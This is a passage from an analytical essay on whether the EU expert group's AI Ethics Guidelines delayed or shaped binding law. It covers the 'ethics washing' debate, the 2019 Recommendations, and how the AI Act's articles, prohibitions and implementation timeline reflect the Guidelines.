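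This answers the charge of nonsense but not the practical worry. Although the definition covers the organisation, the checklist's questions are mostly about the system, and the organisation answers them itself. A government that meant to misuse a system would be unlikely to say so in its answers.

Metzinger seems to have put less weight on the objection later. In Tagesspiegel Background, he and Coeckelbergh repeat that calling a technology trustworthy raises "fundamental conceptual problems", and they include the governments of Hungary and Poland among their examples of possible misuse. But they also call the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable". A year later, he told Forschung & Lehre that the basic European idea was exactly right, and that ethically trustworthy technology could set Europe apart from its competitors. That is very close to the marketing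 argument he had mocked in 2019, except that he wanted the ethics to be real.

### Does ethical debate buy time?

The phrase "ethics washing" had already appeared in the subtitle of Wagner's (2018) chapter *Ethics as an escape from regulation*. In his slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger defines it as ethical debate that someone cultivates "in order to" delay or replace regulation. The charge is therefore a claim about motives, which are difficult to prove.

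Metzinger's favourite example of ethics washing was Facebook's $7.5 million gift to the Technical University of Munich for a centre on AI ethics, rather than the expert group. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he says that nobody believes the initiative is sincere. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head and another co-author of the AI4People paper, replied that the centre had no obligation to Facebook and that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", whatever a company's motives. Lütge has a point, but by the same standard, a debate that delays a necessary law is harmful even when everyone taking part is sincere.

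The evidence about motives within the expert group is mostly Metzinger's own account. In the 2021 interview, he says that large companies want only voluntary commitments, that they become evasive when asked what ethical conduct would mean in business, and that they openly threatened to leave Europe if the EU regulated them. He was a member of the group, so his account deserves some weight. But an open threat to leave is ordinary lobbying against regulation, which is different from using ethics to delay it. Metzinger also admits that industry has one good argument, namely that high standards could drive research and investors to countries with lower ones.

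Klöver and Fanta provide more useful evidence by reporting what the group did. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting proposals on regulation, and their early discussions were heated because DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws. In November 2018 the group suspended that work for fear of not finishing the Guidelines in time, and it was still on hold when the Guidelines came out. An ethics document did therefore delay a discussion of law for about five months. The stated reason was the timetable, not lobbying, although the pause suited DigitalEurope. The Recommendations still appeared in June 2019, close to the date announced in the draft.

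Pachl's main objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, was that a voluntary text was "far too little" and that the debate should move on to legislation. Legislation could settle who is liable when a product that several companies contributed to causes harm, and how a consumer can contest an automated decision. The Guidelines recommend redress, but only a law can provide it. Metzinger agreed that the rules had to be binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate, and he accused both governments and companies of staging ethical debate as a substitute for such rules.

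Some critics have gone further and treated ethics itself as the problem, which Bietti (2020) objects to in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*. She accepts that technology companies use the language of ethics to fend off regulation, but argues that their critics make a similar mistake when they reduce moral philosophy to a public relations tool or an alternative to politics. In the 2021 version, published in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, she criticises Paul Nemitz, a lawyer at the European Commission, for asking which AI problems society can leave to ethics and which need enforceable law. She thinks the choice is false because people need moral reasoning to decide what the law should be.

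Bietti's objection does not really apply to Metzinger, who wanted more ethics and better law. Her test for ethics boards is more relevant. She argues that a board's diversity matters less than whether its decisions can restrain a company that stands to profit. By that standard, replacing ten of the industry members with philosophers would have changed the wording of the Guidelines but not their effect on a company that chose to ignore them.

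Metzinger's remedy was to move the debate to universities. He proposed that the EU spend an eighth of its AI investment on a European ethics hub and a teaching network. This would have benefited universities, which he represented on the group through the European University Association. It would also have given ethicists jobs that did not depend on technology companies. In 2021 he cited new university chairs in AI ethics as an example of the proposals he had failed to get into the group's papers. But he and Coeckelbergh had written in 2020 that the Recommendations included 720 such chairs and that the Commission ignored the idea.

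## Did the guidelines delay binding law or prepare it?

If Metzinger is right about ethics washing, the Guidelines should have delayed or weakened binding rules, whereas the law should draw on the group's work if the defenders are right. The second claim is easier to test because the EU has since passed the AI Act, and the institutions behind it recorded some of their sources.

### The Recommendations of June 2019

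The group presented its 33 Recommendations on 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the Guidelines. The European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* lists growth, competitiveness and inclusion among the aims, and gives governments a role as buyers of AI and as standard-setters. Much of the document concerns research, data, skills and funding, but it also addresses legislators, and in that part the group was bolder than it had been in April.

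ALLAI, an organisation that Dignum and fellow member Catelijne Muller helped to found, lists 15 highlights in its summary of the group's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The first is a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals. The group also asked governments to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance, to restrict automated lethal weapons, and to define red lines together with stakeholders. The term "red lines", which had disappeared from the Guidelines, was therefore back within three months. The most likely reason is that red lines in the Guidelines would have been addressed to companies, as limits on what they should build, whereas the Recommendations left that decision to legislators.

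The group wanted the EU to map its existing laws on AI and then take a risk-based approach to new ones, so that duties would grow with potential harm. For especially risky systems it recommended the precautionary principle, which allows restrictions before the harm is certain. Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI* also reports a proposal to require AI systems to tell people that they are not human. The scoring ban, the risk-based approach and the disclosure duty all have counterparts in the AI Act.

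Several members were still unhappy. Access Now, a digital rights organisation whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi sat on the group, objected that the overriding aim was to spread AI as widely and quickly as possible. It welcomed the scoring ban but wanted clear safeguards and enforcement. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) reported that Hidvegi and Metzinger had publicly condemned the document. The article also criticised it because much of it recommended only "further study".

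The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the opposite criticism. In *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, Chivot (2019) objected that the recommendations emphasized ethics and missed a chance to reform EU privacy law. She liked the proposed regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The AI Act now includes these too.

In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, the legal scholar Veale (2020) criticized the group's framing of the subject, its choice of expertise, and its failure to acknowledge who holds power over the infrastructure of the digital economy. The last criticism is slightly harsh, since ALLAI's list includes a proposal that competition authorities consider a company's data advantages when they assess its market power. But Veale identified a real limit of the approach, which is that rules for individual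 AI systems do little about a company's control over the data and computing that other firms need.

### The White Paper and the proposal

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. She took office in December, but on 19 February 2020 the Commission published only a White Paper, a consultation document that sketched a possible law.

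The White Paper proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and human oversight. In it, the Commission said it had learned from feedback on the Guidelines that existing law already covered several of the seven requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. This is good evidence that the group's work influenced the law.

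Metzinger and Coeckelbergh gave a very different account of the White Paper in Tagesspiegel Background. They complained that the Commission had written it without direct input from the group and without waiting for its final results, and that members had to read about it in the press. They also said that ethics was now "completely absent". Both accounts can be true, since the Commission could use a published text without consulting the people who wrote it. But their complaint counts against the idea that the experts guided the drafting of the law.

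The two philosophers thought the strongest proposal was the conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the rules before it goes on sale. They objected mainly that the Commission wanted these checks only in high-risk sectors. They called the division between high and low risk a potential "Trojan horse", because anything not clearly labelled high-risk could enter the market and do harm later. The Commission partly met this objection in its bill, which classifies systems by use as well as sector, but most AI still falls outside the high-risk category.

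Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels, argued in comments on the White Paper, put online by her research group, LSTS (2022), that the aim should be to ensure trustworthiness rather than to gain trust by any means. For her that meant systems that people can test and contest, and liability rules that make those who take hazardous risks with other people's interests pay for those risks. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so victims must rely mostly on general liability law.

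The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and wrote in the explanatory memorandum that the minimum requirements for high-risk systems derived from the Guidelines. The Commission had an interest in presenting its bill as the result of long consultation, but the claim is plausible because the bill's requirements closely resemble much of the group's list.

### How much of the list became law

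The final text of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) refers to the Guidelines in its recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. Under Recital 7, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. Recital 27 summarises the Guidelines' seven requirements, calls them "non-binding ethical principles", and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Recital 165 encourages providers, the companies that develop or sell AI, to apply elements of the Guidelines voluntarily, even to systems that are not high-risk.

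The binding part is in the articles. The table matches the seven requirements to the main provisions that the European Union adopted.

| Requirement | Main provisions | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: design that allows people to oversee the system; Article 26: trained overseers | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9: risk management; Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Binding for high-risk systems |
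| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of training and test data | Binding for high-risk systems; privacy remains a matter for the General Data Protection Regulation |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13: technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for use; Article 50: disclosure of chatbots and synthetic content | Binding for high-risk systems; Article 50 covers other systems too |
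| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checks for bias in data; Article 16: accessibility; Article 95: stakeholder participation and diverse teams | Binding in part; Article 95 is voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 53: record of energy use for general-purpose models; Article 95: codes on sustainability | Almost entirely voluntary |
| Accountability | Article 17: quality management; Article 43: conformity assessment; Article 73: incident reports; Articles 85 and 86: complaints and explanations | Binding in part; few outside audits and no new right to compensation |

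The AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, which covers the software that ranked 400 job applicants. Under Article 14, the provider must design the software so that overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, override its results and stop it. ALTAI includes questions about most of these points. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must tell applicants that it is using the system. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

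Some of ALTAI's weaknesses remain in the AI Act. Article 14 does not specify how many of the 380 applicants below the cut a person should review. Providers of hiring software carry out the conformity assessment themselves, although regulators can demand the documentation. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so a private employer can still skip it.

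Societal and environmental well-being fared worst. Article 95 of the EU's AI Act requires the authorities to facilitate voluntary codes on the Guidelines and environmental sustainability, with clear objectives and performance indicators. The Commission has also asked for technical standards on energy use, but the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reports in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the standards bodies have not yet delivered them. Makers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, must record the models' energy consumption but are not required to reduce it.

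Parliament tried to go further. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the position Parliament adopted in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. That position would have required every operator, whatever the risk of its system, to "make every effort" to follow six general principles, which were the group's requirements without accountability.

Parliament's article covered all AI, but its text limited how far it would have made the Guidelines binding. For high-risk systems, operators would have satisfied the principles by meeting the detailed requirements. For all other systems, they could have used standards and codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations". The article was dropped in negotiations with the member states, and its content now appears in recital 27, with accountability restored. The loss was therefore limited, although a court could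 have given more weight to an article than to a recital.

### The red lines and Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the EU prohibits, which carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act treats the four areas that Metzinger's subgroup had wanted to forbid very differently from one another.

It is now illegal for public authorities and private companies to score citizens if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the original data, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The final Guidelines, the group's compromise of April 2019, had also required scoring to be justified and proportionate. The ban is enforceable, but its substance is closer to that compromise than to the flat "never" of the December draft.

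Article 5 forbids the police to use facial recognition and similar methods to identify people in public places in real time, except to find certain victims or missing persons, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. These exceptions normally require permission from a judge or an independent authority. Parliament had wanted to ban real-time identification outright. Identifying people later from recorded footage is allowed but classed as high-risk.

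Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Some systems used to fight crime are exempt. The Act does not include covert AI in its list of prohibitions, but Article 50 covers most of what the subgroup asked for.

The AI Act sets no limits on autonomous weapons, because Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Parliament had considered autonomous weapons the most urgent subject in 2018.

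The European Union's *Article 5* (2024) also goes beyond the subgroup's list. It bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bans software that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. And it partly settles the case of predictive policing, which the group had used to illustrate conflicts between principles. The police may not use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits, but forecasts of where crimes will happen remain legal.

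These prohibitions still need interpretation. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices* that each situation requires its own assessment, and the Commission has published non-binding guidelines to help. A company can be fairly sure that it is not allowed to sell an emotion detector for classrooms, but it could reasonably be unsure about a scoring system.

### What applies in December 2026

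The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the transparency rules of Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, when enforcement of all the rules then in force began. On 2 December 2026, two new prohibitions took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Providers of older systems that produce synthetic content had to start marking their output by that date.

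The duties closest to the Guidelines do not apply yet. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states agreed in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring, Articles 9 to 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The first of these duties will start more than eight and a half years after the Guidelines were published.

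The exemption for older systems lengthens the wait. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply must comply only if its design changes significantly, and further copies of the same model are also exempt. An employer could therefore use ranking software dating from 2027 for years without these duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The same amendment weakened the duty to train staff. Companies must now support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee a particular level.

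The binding rules were delayed, but this is poor evidence of ethics washing. The reasons given in the European Union's recitals are that technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. Companies may well have welcomed the extra time, but the stated case for postponement was based on cost and preparation, not on a claim that voluntary ethics made the rules unnecessary.

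### Would the law have come anyway?

The Commission's statements and the similarity between the two texts make it fairly certain that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems derive partly from the Guidelines. It is unclear whether the law would have come later or been weaker without them, because several other factors also favoured earlier and stronger legislation.

Von der Leyen's promise matters most for the timing. She made it three months after the Guidelines appeared, so she evidently did not think they made law unnecessary. They may have helped put the subject on her agenda, but a politician interested in digital policy could have come to it without them. The recitals of the AI Act also mention requests from EU leaders and from Parliament in October 2020, and the risk that member states would pass conflicting rules. The risk of conflicting rules gives the Commission a reason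 to legislate in any market, with or without an ethics panel.

Much of the law's structure comes from product safety law. Since 2008 the EU has had a common framework for products from toys to machinery, under which manufacturers assess risks, keep technical documentation and check conformity before sale. The provisions on risk management, documentation and conformity assessment would probably look similar if the expert group had never met. The group's influence is easier to see in the provisions on human oversight and traceability, two of the gaps the Commission identified from feedback on the Guidelines. The group had much less influence on the rules for general-purpose models, since it assumed that each AI system does one kind of task.

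Some evidence supports the opposite view, that soft law, meaning guidance without legal penalties, competed with regulation. In October 2020, Denmark and 13 other member states urged the Commission to supplement existing legislation with soft law, such as self-regulation and voluntary labels. Metzinger had warned of something similar. But the Commission proposed a binding law six months later, so any delay the argument caused was probably short.

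A comparison with other countries supports neither side fully. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. Guidelines are evidently not enough to bring about a law, though the European case shows that a law can still follow them.

The ethics-washing charge is more convincing when it concerns what the law leaves out. The Guidelines gave negotiators somewhere to put what they did not want to make compulsory. Parliament's general principles went into a recital about the Guidelines, and sustainability and stakeholder participation went into voluntary codes. Legislators could support all of these without imposing an obligation on anyone. The Guidelines may have made it easier to leave these subjects non-binding, but it is at least as likely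 that, without the Guidelines, they would have dropped out of the law entirely.
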